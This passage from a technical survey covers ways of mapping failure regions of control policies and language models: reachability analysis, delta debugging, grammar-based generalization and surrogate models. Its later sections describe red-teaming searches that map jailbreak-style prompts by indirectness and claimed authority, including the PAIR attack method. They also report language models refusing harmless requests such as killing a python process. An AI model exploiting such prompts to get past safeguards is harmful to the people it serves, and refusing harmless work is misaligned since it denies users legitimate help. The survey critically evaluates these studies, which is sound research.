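| ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe without the new samples | 308 | 90.3% | 3.4% | 39 s |
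| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Giving up certainty produced a region with higher coverage than PREMAP's and about a seventh as many boxes, which makes it easier to read. The chosen outputs in these tests were particular actions rather than crashes, so the region shows where the network chooses an action but not where that action leads to failure.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, it applies to each box separately, so when the method tests a thousand candidates, one bad box may pass by luck. Dividing the permitted 0.1% chance of error by the number of candidates would fix this and only double the samples per box. Second, a box that already contains enough of the original samples passes without any new ones, so the method uses the same samples to choose the box and to confirm it.

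Some uses of a failure region can tolerate a few states that are not failures. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a second network to mark the states from which a controlled system stays safe. The marking is valid only if it includes no unsafe state and no state from which the system moves to an unmarked one. An earlier training method searched for violations of these conditions one at a time. Clement and colleagues use boxes from decision trees to map whole regions of violations, then draw many states from them. They check each state before training on it, so a state wrongly included in a region only wastes a little time.

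On a simulated robot arm, the share of safe states included in the finished marking rose from 49% to 70%, and the average time to a verified result fell from more than two hours to 29 minutes. When training on the arm used states drawn from the whole space instead of from the regions, it never reached a verified result within the limit of 5,000 rounds. The figures are averages of only three runs, and the violations are errors in the marking, not failures of the policy. The results are still good evidence that correcting a network over regions can work better than correcting it point by point.

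### Working backwards through a run

A preimage covers only one decision, but a crash usually follows many. *Backward reachability* extends the preimage to whole runs. It starts with the unsafe states, finds the states that lead into them in one step, then the states that lead into those, and so on.

*DRIP* (2022) distinguishes the states that reach the target under the tested policy from those that reach it under at least one policy. The second set always contains the first. Neither set isolates avoidable failures. To do that, the tester would also need to find the states that reach the target under every policy and remove them from the first set.

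*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) computes each step back in three stages. It first draws a box, without using the network, around all states from which some permitted action could reach the target. It then finds linear upper and lower bounds on the network's action in this box. Finally, it draws a smaller box around the states from which some action between those bounds reaches the target. This smaller box becomes the target for the next step back, including any safe states inside it.

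A car approaching a level crossing shows how these errors build up. The crossing is 10 m long, and the car must not be on it when a train passes. The car's policy holds its speed constant, at some value between 20 and 25 m/s. When the train passes, the unsafe states are those in which the car is 0 to 10 m from the far end of the crossing. One second earlier, the unsafe distances were 20 to 30 m for a car at 20 m/s and 25 to 35 m for a car at 25 m/s. On a plot of distance against speed, the true unsafe set is now slanted, and a box around it runs from 20 to 35 m. The true set has an area of 50 units and the box has an area of 75, so a third of the box wrongly marks safe states as unsafe.

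The table continues this for four seconds. In the third column, the bounds on the network are slightly loose, so the program has to allow for speed changes of up to 1 m/s each second. The last column uses the largest box that fits inside the previous step's result, which gives an inner approximation.

| Seconds back | Precision of outer box, exact bounds | Precision of outer box, loose bounds | Coverage of inner box |
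|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 13% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% | 3% |
| 4 | 33% | 8% | 0.8% |

The outer box always contains every failure and the inner box contains only failures, but within a few steps both describe the failures poorly. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes inner approximations and splits the space into smaller parts to improve them, particularly when the inner box comes out empty. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) covers nonlinear systems. It replaces their motion with a piecewise-linear approximation that allows everything the real system can do, which adds another source of error.

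Better bounds can make the outer set much smaller. For a simple system with a position and a speed, Kotha and colleagues worked back ten steps from an obstacle, and repeated tightening reduced the set's volume by four orders of magnitude. The smaller set still contains every state that leads to the obstacle, so at most about one in 10,000 states in the original set can have been a real failure, and blocking the policy throughout that set would almost always have been unnecessary.

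*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses backward reachability to compute an outer set of states that may reach the target and an inner set of states that must reach it. When the target is a crash, only the inner set is a proven region of failures.

### Policies that see through a camera

When a policy takes camera images as input, no formula links a vehicle's position to the image its camera records, and the space of images is too large to search. Chakraborty and Bansal, in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), therefore look for failures among the vehicle's physical states. A simulator supplies the image for each state, and the policy chooses an action from that image. They use these actions to compute the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states that lead to an unsafe one at any point within a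 time limit. The images recorded from states in the tube are the ones that cause failures.

This gives a region in readable units, such as metres from the centre of a runway. Unlike a box of pixel values around one photograph, the region can contain images that look very different from each other. But it lacks the guarantee of a certified box, because the tube is a numerical approximation that depends on simulated images.

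*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses neural networks to compute such tubes for an aircraft that taxis along a runway guided by a camera. It then uses the failures it finds to train an improved version of the policy and a monitor that hands control to a backup.

### The model, the shape and the failures elsewhere

Every certificate assumes a model of how the world responds. On a wet road the braking car might slow down at only 2.5 m/s², and a car starting from 40 m or further would then crash if its initial speed were above 14.1 m/s, instead of above 20 m/s. The region "above 20 m/s" would still contain only crashes, but it would cover 63% of the crashes from those distances instead of 100%. A proof that the car is safe when it starts at 15 to 20 m/s would be wrong.

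If the model's error has a known limit, the tester can allow for it. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves that when a learned function is never off by more than a fixed amount, its preimage lies between two preimages of the true function, one with the threshold lowered by that amount and one with it raised. Suppose a model predicts the car's stopping distance to within 2 m. Then starts at 40 m or further certainly crash above 20.5 m/s and are certainly safe below 19.5 m/s. It is hard to find a limit that holds everywhere, including on roads where nobody has tested the car.

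Clement and colleagues encountered this problem with a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They verified a set of safe states from which a backup controller would keep the car inside its corridor, assuming that the corridor's width never changed. In a realistic simulator with obstacles and delayed steering, the backup controller alone crashed in four of five runs. A filter that used the safe set to switch between the main and backup controllers had no crashes in five runs. But the filter also braked whenever it predicted that the car would leave the safe set, and the proof did not cover braking, so the crash-free runs are evidence for the whole system more than for the proof.

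The shape of a region also limits how useful a proof is. Clement and colleagues' boxes fitted poorly when the task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, because the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved. Their finished marking included 45% of the safe states, compared with 46% for the older method, but took a quarter of the time. More flexible shapes fit better but take longer to compute and are harder to read. Even a box is a list of 6,144 limits when there are 3,072 pixel values, which gives an engineer little idea of what the images have in common.

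A certificate also doesn't show how many failures lie outside the certified region. The certified box for the braking car, from 20 to 70 m and 20 to 25 m/s, contains only crashes, but just 38% of them are avoidable, and these make up only 26% of all avoidable crashes. The tester could not learn either figure from the certificate. An outer approximation contains every failure, but only for the unsafe condition, range of inputs and number of steps that the tester specified, so a set computed for ten steps can exclude a crash that takes eleven.

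## Widening one failure by experiment

The proofs in the previous section require the network's weights or a model of how the world responds to its actions. A tester who has neither can still change one part of the seed failure and run the system again. Software engineers automated this kind of experiment around 2000, originally to shorten bug reports.

### Shrinking the seed failure

*Delta debugging* shrinks a failing input until removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Zeller describes the algorithm, which grew out of joint work with Ralf Hildebrandt, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. The algorithm cuts the input in half and tests each half. If one half fails, it discards the other and starts again with the smaller input. If neither fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, and tests each piece alone and then the input without that piece.

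In Zeller's main example, the Mozilla browser crashed when it printed a web page of 896 lines. The method reduced the page to one line after 57 tests, and a second round reduced that line to the tag `<SELECT>`, which creates a menu. It also reduced 95 recorded user actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it.

Shrinking a failing input already generalizes the failure. If the browser still crashes without the other 895 lines, the crash doesn't depend on them, so other pages with the same tag will probably crash it too. This assumes that other text around the tag doesn't prevent the crash, which is plausible for a browser but less so for a language model.

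Delta debugging may not find the shortest failing input, because removing two elements at once might still leave an input that fails. Ruling that out could take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the input's length. More seriously, the algorithm can switch from one failure to another as it shortens the input. Zeller fed random characters to FLEX, a tool for building text-processing programs. When any crash counted, delta debugging reduced the input to 2,121 characters, but these caused a different crash from the original. When the program had to crash at the same point and through the same chain of calls as before, 6,749 characters remained.

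### Replacing parts with categories

Even a short failing input doesn't show which of its parts could change without stopping the failure. In *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs*, Gopinath, Kampmann and colleagues (2020) address this with a method called DDSET, which needs a *grammar*, a set of rules for building valid inputs from named categories. In a grammar for arithmetic, for example, an expression can be a number, an expression in parentheses, or two expressions joined by an operator.

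Their example is a calculator that fails on `1 + ((2 * 3 / 4))`. DDSET generalizes this seed failure as follows:

1. Shrink the input. The result is `((4))`.
2. Replace the whole input with random expressions, such as `100` or `2 + 3`. The calculator handles these correctly, so the input as a whole can't vary freely.
3. Keep the outer parentheses and replace `(4)` with random expressions. Most of the results have only one pair of parentheses and work, so the inner pair has to stay.
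4. Replace `4` with random expressions. `((1))`, `((3 * 4))` and all the others fail, so `4` becomes "any expression".

The final region is "any expression in double parentheses". Shrinking alone could not have found it, because deleting the 4 from `((4))` leaves `(())`, which isn't valid arithmetic and so doesn't show whether the 4 matters.

Shrinking comes first partly because a shorter input has fewer parts to test. It also removes duplicate causes, which can mislead the later steps. In `((1)) + ((2 * 3)) - ((5))`, a tester can replace any one of the three terms and the calculator still fails, because the other two have double parentheses. If the tester concluded that all three could vary at once, the region would include `1 + 2 - 3`, which the calculator handles correctly. DDSET guards against this by testing each replaceable part again while also varying the others. This check is necessary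 even after shrinking. One JavaScript bug requires the same name in two places, but the reducer's shortest input contains the name three times, so each one seems replaceable on its own.

Some parts can only vary together. The program `v=0; v=1/v` divides by zero, and changing the name in only one statement would prevent this. DDSET looks for identical parts that it couldn't replace separately and gives them all the same new value, as in `x=0; x=1/x`. If that doesn't preserve the failure, it tries smaller groups. For a bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, it found that two of the three uses of a name had to match and the third didn't matter.

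### Inputs that prove nothing

Each test has three possible outcomes. A *fail* means the original failure happened again, a *pass* means the program handled a valid input correctly, and *unresolved* means the program rejected the input before reaching the code in question. Grammars often allow such inputs. For instance, a JavaScript grammar may permit almost any expression on the left of an equals sign, although the language accepts only a few kinds.

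DDSET does not widen a part of the input if even one replacement makes the test pass. It ignores unresolved tests, in which the program rejects the input, and draws new inputs until it has enough valid ones. Counting unresolved tests as passes could let one malformed input block a correct generalization, while counting them as failures could make a part appear irrelevant only because the program rejected every replacement. When DDSET can't produce any valid replacement, it leaves the part as it is, which may make the region too small.

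Invalid inputs never occur in practice, so a region's description can include or exclude them, whichever makes it simpler. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025) uses this to simplify descriptions of failing sequences of actions. In its example, an online shop fails when a customer adds the same item to the cart twice and then removes it. The description only has to accept failing sequences and reject passing ones, so it can leave out the shop's rules about logging in and out, which a description of exactly the failing sequences would have to include.

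### Results on 22 software bugs

Gopinath and colleagues tested DDSET on 22 reported bugs in programs for JavaScript, Clojure and Lua and in the Unix commands `find` and `grep`. DDSET ran up to 100 tests to check each replacement. The Rhino bug took 14,015 runs in total, while the quickest took 117. The researchers then generated new inputs from each finished pattern. On average, 86.5% of these were valid, and 99.9% of the valid ones failed.

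This is strong evidence of high precision, but only for inputs that resemble the generator's. DDSET used random expansions of the grammar both to accept each replacement and to evaluate the result, so both stages would miss any kind of exception that the generator almost never produces. Even if all 100 sampled inputs fail, up to about 3% of the generator's inputs could still be exceptions at each step.

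The 99.9% doesn't measure coverage, because, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge, other patterns may trigger the same bug without appearing in the result. For example, the calculator fails on any text with two opening parentheses in a row and, later on, two closing ones, so it also fails on `((2) + (3))`. That input lies outside the region because no single expression in it is enclosed in double parentheses. Taken literally, the pattern even leaves out the seed failure, which starts with `1 +`. A developer would naturally read the pattern as "double parentheses anywhere in the input", which is right for this calculator, but the tests on the shortened input don't establish it. Gopinath and colleagues propose testing this in future work by adding material around the input. For some bugs, there was also little to generalize. One pattern for `grep` kept 61 of the 64 characters in the shortened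 command.

### From grammars to scenarios

For a driving policy, a scenario language can replace the grammar. Its categories might be the weather, the type of road, and the position and speed of each vehicle. The shrinking step carries over easily. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method that removes the other vehicles from a scenario one at a time and leaves each one out if the failure still happens without it.

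The braking car has only two variables, d and v, so the tester has nothing to remove and can start widening. From the seed at 70 m and 25 m/s, the tester first frees d by drawing random distances while keeping the speed at 25 m/s. Every run crashes, so the tester keeps d free and tries wider categories for v.

| Region to test | Share of starts that crash | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| any distance, 25 m/s | 100% | free the distance |
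| any distance, any speed | 42% | reject |
| any distance, 15 to 30 m/s | 77% | reject |
| any distance, above 20 m/s | 100% | accept |

The number of tests matters most in the third row. With ten random starts, there is about a 7% chance that all of them crash and the tester wrongly accepts the region. With a hundred, the chance is negligible.

The categories matter just as much. If the scenario language had only "slow" for speeds up to 15 m/s and "fast" for the rest, the tester would have to reject "fast" and would be left with cars travelling at exactly 25 m/s. An arithmetic grammar has natural categories such as digits, numbers and expressions, but someone has to choose where to divide speeds. The search above found the right boundary only because the language happened to have a category starting at 20 m/s.

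Only 37% of the starts in the accepted region are avoidable crashes. The tester can fix this by treating unavoidable crashes as unresolved. The remaining starts above 20 m/s all crash, so the region becomes "faster than 20 m/s, where a crash was avoidable". If the tester counted unavoidable crashes as passes instead, every start closer than 62.5 m at 25 m/s would pass, and the tester could never let the distance vary freely. Distinguishing avoidable from unavoidable crashes requires an oracle like that of Jain and colleagues, which searches for a safe alternative policy.

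### Policies that behave randomly

DDSET assumes that the same input always gives the same result. Suppose instead that the car's policy brakes at 65 m in one run out of five, and at 40 m in the rest. A car that starts at 70 m and 25 m/s then crashes in 80% of its runs, and so does every other car at that speed that could have stopped in time. Because a single pass stops DDSET from widening, the tester could free the distance only if 100 runs in a row crashed, which has a chance of about one in five billion.

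The tester therefore has to choose a failure rate at which a start counts as a failure, and run each start several times. With a threshold of one half and 30 runs per start, a start that crashes 80% of the time will appear safe in about one set of runs in 19,000, and one that crashes 20% of the time will appear unsafe in about one in 4,300. Errors are more common near the threshold, where a start that crashes 60% of the time will appear safe in about one set in ten. Among 100 such starts, some will almost certainly appear safe, so the tester also has to tolerate a few apparent exceptions before rejecting a region.

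For a fixed number of runs, using a new start each time estimates a region's average failure rate more accurately than repeating starts, because it samples more of the region. But an average of 80% could mean that every start crashes in four runs out of five, or that four fifths of the starts always crash and the rest never do. In the second case, the region is too wide and the tester should split it. Running each start twice is enough to tell these two cases apart, because the two outcomes will differ for 32% of starts in the first case and for none in the second.

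*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts delta debugging to tests whose results vary between runs. The paper evaluates the method on a lift dispatcher, a simulated rover steered by a neural network, and simulated robots controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images and written instructions into movements. GR00T builds its actions from random noise, so it can pick up an object in one run and drop it in the next. The rover's behaviour varies mainly because of timing and the simulator.

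The method runs the original test 30 times, groups similar failures together and picks the most common group. It then runs each shortened test 30 times. A shortened test must produce the chosen failure nearly as often as the original does. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, for example, the shortened test must fail in at least 12. Its failures must also be similar enough to the original ones that a statistical test finds no difference. This helps prevent the method from switching to a different failure, but the check is weak when there are few failures to compare.

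On one of the rover's three circuits, the final shortened tests reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average with 10 runs per check, and every time with 30. The average time for a reduction rose from 2.0 to 3.3 hours. With 40 runs, it rose to 12 hours and the shortened tests were no more reliable. These averages come from five reductions per setting. On the other two circuits, the differences in reliability were not statistically significant.

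Shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to shorter runs leaving out stretches in which chance events could change the outcome. Their acceptance rule probably also contributes, because it rejects tests that fail much less often than the original but not those that fail more often. A tester who builds a region around a shortened run should therefore measure the region's precision on full-length runs, where the failure rate may be lower.

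Valle and colleagues only shorten runs, and widening a failure would take far more tests. If each of the 14,015 tests for the Rhino bug had to run 30 times, the roughly 420,000 runs would take 292 days on one machine at a minute per simulation. Their faster version of delta debugging provisionally accepts a shortened test after a single run, repeats it later, and goes back if the repeats don't confirm the result. This significantly reduced the time for the three longest robot tasks. A tester could widen a failure in the same way, then do a full set of repeated runs before accepting the final region.

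### Shrinking prompts

Language models' outputs can vary between runs, and their inputs have no strict grammar. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging to a prompt with worked examples for translating programming requests into logical formulas. They kept a deletion only if the model still gave the right formulas on two runs, and recorded the test as unresolved if the second run differed. Across six models and two levels of randomness, they removed an average of 65% of the examples' text.

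Two matching runs were not always enough to show that a shortened prompt worked reliably. In ten further runs at the higher level of randomness, only three of the six models gave fully correct answers every time with their shortened prompts. Recording inconsistent results as unresolved is reasonable when shrinking a prompt, since it only means keeping a piece of text, but it would be misleading when widening a failure. DDSET discards unresolved tests and draws new ones, so a region where half the prompts failed only some of the time could appear to contain only reliable failures.

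The shortened prompts were also partly specific to the model. At the lower level of randomness, the prompt from Gemma 2 9B gave usable output on all five other models, but the one from Qwen 2.5 32B did so on none. If failures behave the same way, a tester can't assume a region found for one model also applies to another.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first shrinks a failing input and then widens the failure. It studies harmless requests that language models refuse, which is a failure of usefulness rather than safety. The method deletes whole sentences and then single words for as long as the model still refuses. A small language model judges whether each response is a refusal, and it agreed with human judges on 394 of 400 responses. In one example, the method reduces "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the single word "kill".

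Another model then writes new requests that contain the fragment, look sensitive and have a harmless purpose. Two more models check that the requests are harmless. The region is therefore "harmless, sensitive-looking requests that contain this fragment". In Zhou and colleagues' test, Qwen3 30B refused only 29.6% of 352 new requests with one fragment, 37.9% with two and 31.1% with three. The benchmark that supplied the original requests, which are deliberately difficult, had a refusal rate of 29.4%, so new requests with one fragment were refused about as often as those in the benchmark. Some models refused more often, up to 76.6% with two fragments, but all were far below DDSET's 99.9%.

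The fragments often contributed to the original refusals, even though they didn't reliably cause refusals elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues replaced only the fragment in a refused request, for instance "kill" with "terminate", Qwen3 30B answered 61% of the requests it had refused from the same benchmark. They warn that the parts of a prompt interact, and that a shortened prompt may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full one. A language model's response to "kill" depends on whether the next words are "a python process", whereas the calculator fails on double parentheses whatever else the input contains.

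## Learning a region from many failures

Experiments on one failing input show what that failure depends on, but the policy may also fail in other ways. A tester who has run the policy hundreds of times can use all the results, including the runs that passed. A learning program treats each run as an example labelled pass or fail and looks for a description that covers the failures but not the passes.

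### Tests near the boundary

Suppose the braking car starts 70 m from the obstacle. It crashes at 22 and 25 m/s and stops in time at 5 and 10 m/s. Every rule of the form "faster than s" fits these results if s is between 10 and 22. If the program picks 10, only half of the starts in the region will crash. Another safe run at 3 m/s would exclude none of these rules, but one at 19 m/s would exclude most of them, and 91% of the starts covered by the loosest remaining rule would crash. Crashes near the boundary help by excluding limits that are too high. Without the crash at 22 m/s, the program could have set the limit as high as 25 and missed half the crashes.

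The tester can find the boundary quickly by always testing the middle of the range still in doubt. Starting from 0 to 30 m/s, ten such tests locate the boundary to within 0.03 m/s, while ten random speeds leave a range of 5.4 m/s on average. With two variables the boundary is a line, so the tester has to repeat the search in many places. Tests near a known boundary also can't reveal a second group of failures elsewhere.

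### Failure models

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learn rules that predict which tests of a system will fail. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a set of random tests and give each a score, which is negative if the run fails and further from zero the clearer the result is. If failures or passes are scarce, create more tests between neighbouring examples of the scarcer kind and run those too.
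2. Train seven types of *surrogate*, a model that predicts a test's score without running the system. Use whichever type has the smallest average error on results held back from training.
3. Draw a new random test and predict its score. If the prediction would still be on the same side of zero after adding or subtracting the average error, record the predicted score. Otherwise run the system, record the real score and retrain the surrogates.
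4. When the time runs out, turn the scores into passes and failures and learn if-then rules from them.

For example, suppose the surrogate's average error is 2. If it predicts a score of 8, the real score is probably between 6 and 10, so the method records a pass without running the test. If it predicts −1, the real score could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the method runs the test. The method therefore runs mostly tests near the boundary and relies on predictions for the rest. Individual errors can exceed the average, so some labels may be wrong, but on 12 requirements that were quick to check, only 1.4% of the recorded tests were mislabelled.

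Jodat and colleagues compared this with two methods that choose tests near an estimated boundary and run them all. They used 16 requirements for aircraft control software and a network system, and gave each method the same amount of time.

| How the method chose tests | Precision | Coverage of failures |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 57% | 83% |
| near a straight estimated boundary | 62% | 87% |
| near the thresholds of a decision tree | 64% | 85% |
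| at random, with surrogates replacing some runs | 72% | 88% |

The rules learned with surrogates classified 83% of new random tests correctly. Sampling near the boundary improved on random testing, but surrogates helped more. One run of the network system took about four and a half minutes, and surrogates could label far more tests in the same time.

A precision of 72% is low for a region of failures, since more than a quarter of the tests in it pass. The 88% figure measures coverage directly, which the grammar-based experiments on software bugs did not do. Coverage could be measured here because random tests of these systems produced enough failures to count. None of the 16 cases involved a neural policy. The method needs only inputs and scores, so a tester could apply it to one, but the precision and coverage may be different.

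### Two rules and the failures behind them

The network system divides a router's bandwidth among eight classes of traffic so that video calls don't freeze when someone downloads a large file. Jodat and colleagues learned the rule that network quality fails when the combined traffic in classes 5, 6 and 7 exceeds 75% of their combined maximum. Their other main example is an autopilot that must reach a requested altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. It fails if, for the first 300 seconds, the pitch control points the nose steeply down and the throttle is at 0.1 or less.

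They call the failures behind both rules *spurious*, because the tests break an assumption about the conditions in which the system should work. Any router slows down when it is overloaded, and according to the aircraft's handbook, a climb needs enough throttle and a nose that isn't pointing down. These failures really happen, unlike spurious counterexamples, and are closer to the braking car's unavoidable crashes. An aircraft may still need a safeguard against a pilot who sets the controls this way.

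A network engineer confirmed that all seven rules for the router described overload. For the autopilot, the handbook explained 47 of the 56 rules. The other nine may describe real faults or other conditions in which nobody should expect the aircraft to climb. Telling which would take more expertise. A tester looking for unsafe behaviour should start with those nine.

The learner could find the router rule only because Jodat and colleagues gave it sums of traffic classes as variables. They knew that traffic adds up, tried 248 sets of variables, and kept the two that gave accurate rules. Separate limits on each class would have described the same failures badly. If the three classes had equal maximums and all loads were equally likely, separate limits that included only loads above the combined 75% limit would cover at most 22% of those loads. The engineer said he could not have come up with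 the combined limit himself. He then checked the source code and found that these three classes have priority over the others.

### Maps of failure

A map divides the space into cells before the search begins and reports a result for each cell. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents such maps for three language models. The maps place each prompt by two properties, how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. A language model scores both properties from 0 to 1, and dividing each axis into 25 steps gives 625 cells.

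The search starts from 100 prompts and produces 15,000 variants. Two other language models rate each reply for ten kinds of harm, and the prompt's score is the highest of the ten ratings. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest score so far. A cell counts as failing if that score is above 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Cells failing | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
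| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Each cell of the map shows only the worst prompt that the search found there, so the map doesn't support Munshi and colleagues' description of Llama-3-8B as having a "near-universal vulnerability surface". For Llama-3-8B, the search tried an average of 38 prompts per filled cell. Suppose only 5% of the prompts in a cell lead to a harmful reply. Even if the search had drawn its 38 prompts at random, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them failed and turned the whole cell red. The models also sample their words at random, so a cell's score may come from one unlucky reply that the same prompt would rarely produce again.

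A failing cell therefore establishes only that at least one failure exists there, whereas every situation in a certain-failure cell of an abstraction fails.

The share of failing cells also depends on the search. In a rival method called PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to attack another. With the same target model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the same number of queries as the map above, PAIR filled 395 cells. Of these, 73 (18%) failed, compared with 64% for the map.

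An empty cell is easy to mistake for a safe one. Munshi and colleagues tested three defences that filter or rewrite prompts before Llama-3-8B receives them. With the strongest, the search filled only about 117 cells, and about 107 of those failed. Of the 370 cells that had failed before, 27% still failed, at most about ten were found safe, and around 260 had no prompt in them. The defence may have worked in those 260, but the map can't show whether it did.

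The map for GPT-5-Mini shows no failures, but it is weak evidence that the model has none. The model's highest score was exactly 0.50 with all four search methods tried on it, just short of the threshold. An unrelated attack on GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at exactly 0.50. The score weights the judges' yes-or-no votes and their stated probabilities equally, so the formula may often produce 0.50, for instance when one half is at its maximum and the other is at zero. GPT-5-Mini's filled cells averaged 0.47. Since none exceeded 0.50, at least 70% of them must have scored above 0.4, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed most of the map from safe to failing. GPT-5-Mini does still look safer than the other two models.

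A tester could turn such a map into a set of regions by writing new prompts for each failing cell and counting how many cause failures. Thirty prompts for each of Llama-3-8B's 370 cells would take 11,100 runs, fewer than the search used. The results might vary widely within a cell, because neither axis records what the prompt asks for. A question about fraud and one about violence can share a cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority.

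### Following one factor, or one run

Some recent methods look for the boundary itself. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) introduces *failure-boundary profiles* for driving and robot navigation. Each profile records how an agent's behaviour changes as one factor of a scene changes step by step. In one scene, a car must drive between two parked cars that stand closer together in each test. Below a certain width, one of the two agents tested no longer enters the gap. The usual driving score can hide this change, because an agent that hits things can still raise its score by making progress along the route.

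A profile is easy to read, but it describes only one line through the space. The critical width might differ in rain or at a higher speed, and the tester would need a new profile for each combination of conditions.

Each point on a profile requires many runs if the agent behaves randomly. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, could replace some of these runs, much as a surrogate does. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models place the boundary correctly. It compares pairs of nearby conditions, such as two positions of an object, and checks whether the robot's predicted success rate changes in the same direction and by the same amount as in the reference environment. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time in one position and 30% in the other, but the world model predicts 70% and 60%, the direction is right, but the predicted drop is 10 percentage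 points instead of 50, and a tester who relied on that model would hardly notice the boundary.

A boundary can also lie within a single run. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, place it at the moment when the policy's chance of completing the task first falls below a chosen level, usually 50%. To estimate this chance, they reset a simulator to the same moment 16 to 32 times and let the policy continue. Their policies control a robot arm that puts a block on a coaster, sweeps a cube into a dustpan or plugs in a connector.

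Finding the phase where a run failed by resetting the simulator takes many simulations, so Chen and colleagues also use a quicker estimate. They divide each task into phases, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and assume the run failed in the first phase that the robot never completes. In 192 failed runs, this estimate matched the phase found by resetting the simulator 78% of the time. Always guessing the most common phase would have matched 52% of the time. The agreement depends heavily on the phases, which someone has to define by hand for each task. When Chen and colleagues merged them into two, it fell to 45%.

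The chance of recovery is measured under the tested policy, so this boundary doesn't show where the policy went wrong. The braking car always behaves the same way, so its chance of avoiding a crash from 70 m at 25 m/s is already zero. A better policy could still avoid the crash until the car is 62.5 m away.

The boundary also moves when the policy changes. After Chen and colleagues trained a policy on their labels, the point of no return came 31 steps later in the run. The chance of recovery rose by 21 percentage points near the old boundary, but by only 4 points well beyond it. A region learned from the old policy would therefore contain many situations that the new policy could handle.

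### Blocks and points

A few failures are more likely to reveal a region if failures occur close together. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) examined whether they do for policies trained by trial and error on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They trained three policies per task with different algorithms and ran up to 100,000 tests on each.

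Some failures formed solid blocks, often in the same part of the space for all three policies, while others were isolated points surrounded by passes. The blocks tended to lie where the task was hardest, such as starts with the cart already moving fast. A block found for one policy may therefore be a good first guess for another policy trained on the same task. The isolated points can't be used this way. Some of them may also be small blocks that the tests were too far apart to show, since 100,000 tests are about 1/300 of each range apart over two variables and about 1/18 apart over the pole task's four.

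Separately trained policies passed every test that the others had failed in these three tasks, so all the failures were avoidable.

Lin and colleagues use these patterns to choose tests. A person guesses which values make the task hardest, and the method starts there but spreads its tests evenly over the whole space. It assumes that failures fill a box of a certain size and avoids testing the same box twice. On a pole-balancing policy that failed in about 0.2% of random tests, it took 63 tests on average to find a first failure, compared with 492 for random testing. In the valley task, where the person's guess was slightly off, it took 444 tests, while a method that searched toward low rewards took 96.

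A search guided by rewards, or by scores like those that surrogates predict, works only if the scores differ between safe runs. In the pole task, every successful run earned exactly 500 points, so the score didn't indicate how close a run was to the boundary. In the landing task, some safe starts in the middle of the space scored worse than others closer to the failures, which sent the search in the wrong direction.

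The choice of search also affects which failures a learner is trained on. One rival method used MAP-Elites, the same type of search that Munshi and colleagues used. It found many failures in the pole task, but concentrated on variants of those it had already found and missed a cluster at one edge of the space. A program trained on its results would have learned that the edge was safe, or would have had no examples from there.

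The method has also been tested on a robot with 47 starting variables, but nobody could map its failures because even two values per variable would give about 140 trillion combinations to test.

### Extending rules by symmetry

Knowledge of the task can extend a description to situations where the tester has no examples. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LEGIBLE, which starts from rules for what a policy normally does rather than from failures.

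In Pac-Man, the policy might have learned not to go north when there is a wall to the north. The game works the same way in every direction, so LEGIBLE rotates this rule by 90 degrees to get "don't go east when there is a wall to the east", and does the same for south and west. In driving tasks, it swaps left and right or applies a rule about one nearby vehicle to the others. A person has to supply these symmetries.

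LEGIBLE then runs the policy with the extended rules enforced. If the average reward rises by a statistically significant amount, the policy had learned the right behaviour in some situations but not in corresponding ones. In two Pac-Man levels, for example, policies avoided walls to the north when there was no food that way, but had learned only narrower versions of the rule for other directions. The conditions of the extended rules describe the situations in which the policy is weak.

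Tappler and colleagues tested the method on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 0% to 4% of randomly generated ones. In driving, 5% to 16% of the extended rule sets did, but random ones revealed weaknesses more often in three of the five tasks. With a significance threshold of 5%, up to one rule set in twenty could pass by chance even if enforcing it made no difference, so the 5% result in driving is very weak evidence. The symmetries seem to have helped in Pac-Man, where they hold exactly, but not reliably in driving.

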